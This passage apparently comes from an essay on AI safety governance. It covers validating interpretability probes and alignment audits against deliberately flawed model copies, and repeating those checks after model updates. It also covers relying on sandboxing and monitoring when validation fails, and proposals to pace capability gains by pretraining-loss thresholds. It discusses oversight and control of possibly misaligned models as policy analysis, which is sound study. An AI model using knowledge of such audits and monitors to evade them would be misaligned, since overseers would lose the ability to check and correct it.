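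Anthropic has introduced a 14-day window before it uses a new model for capabilities research, according to *AI's familiar chorus, 2048-bit RSA and agentic shopping isn't for everyone* (Mathur, 2026). A team could plausibly refit its probes in that time. Building and auditing 59 flawed copies of a frontier model would probably take longer, unless AI agents did much of the work.

Developers also have reason to repeat these checks between new releases. OpenAI notes in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A developer could run the threshold check, which takes few resources, after every update, and repeat the whole procedure after new pretraining, long reinforcement learning or a surprising gain in ability.

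If validation fails, the developer can't count a clean audit as evidence and has to judge whether its other safeguards are enough without it. The failure doesn't mean the model is misaligned. OpenAI already relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and it could do the same for a model whose internals it can't yet read. This may get expensive. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) quotes Google's expectation that containing and overseeing its own agents will take "increasingly costly measures".

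### Limiting the size of each step

All of this would be easier if each new model were only slightly more capable than the last. In November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise over time, and companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI has also suggested tracking progress by perplexity, which is calculated from a model's pretraining loss and measures how well the model predicts text.

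Suppose companies agreed to stop and revalidate their tools each time the loss fell by 0.02, a figure chosen only for illustration. OpenAI's first model to produce groundbreaking mathematics had a loss of 0.76, so getting from there to 0.70 would take three steps. Each step would take about 11 months at the rate METR measured before February 2026, but less than seven weeks at the rate since then. Limiting the size of each step therefore doesn't guarantee researchers enough time. Only the requirement to demonstrate safeguards can give them that time, and only if companies actually wait when a demonstration fails.

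Mathur doubts that they will, since no company has followed through on its earlier calls to slow down. Amodei's competing proposal would let governments block training or deployment, which would make the limits harder to ignore.

Perplexity also has the same limits as the pretraining loss it is calculated from. A company could train a new model from random initialization to exactly the same loss as the old one without using any of its allowance, but every probe would need to be converted or replaced.
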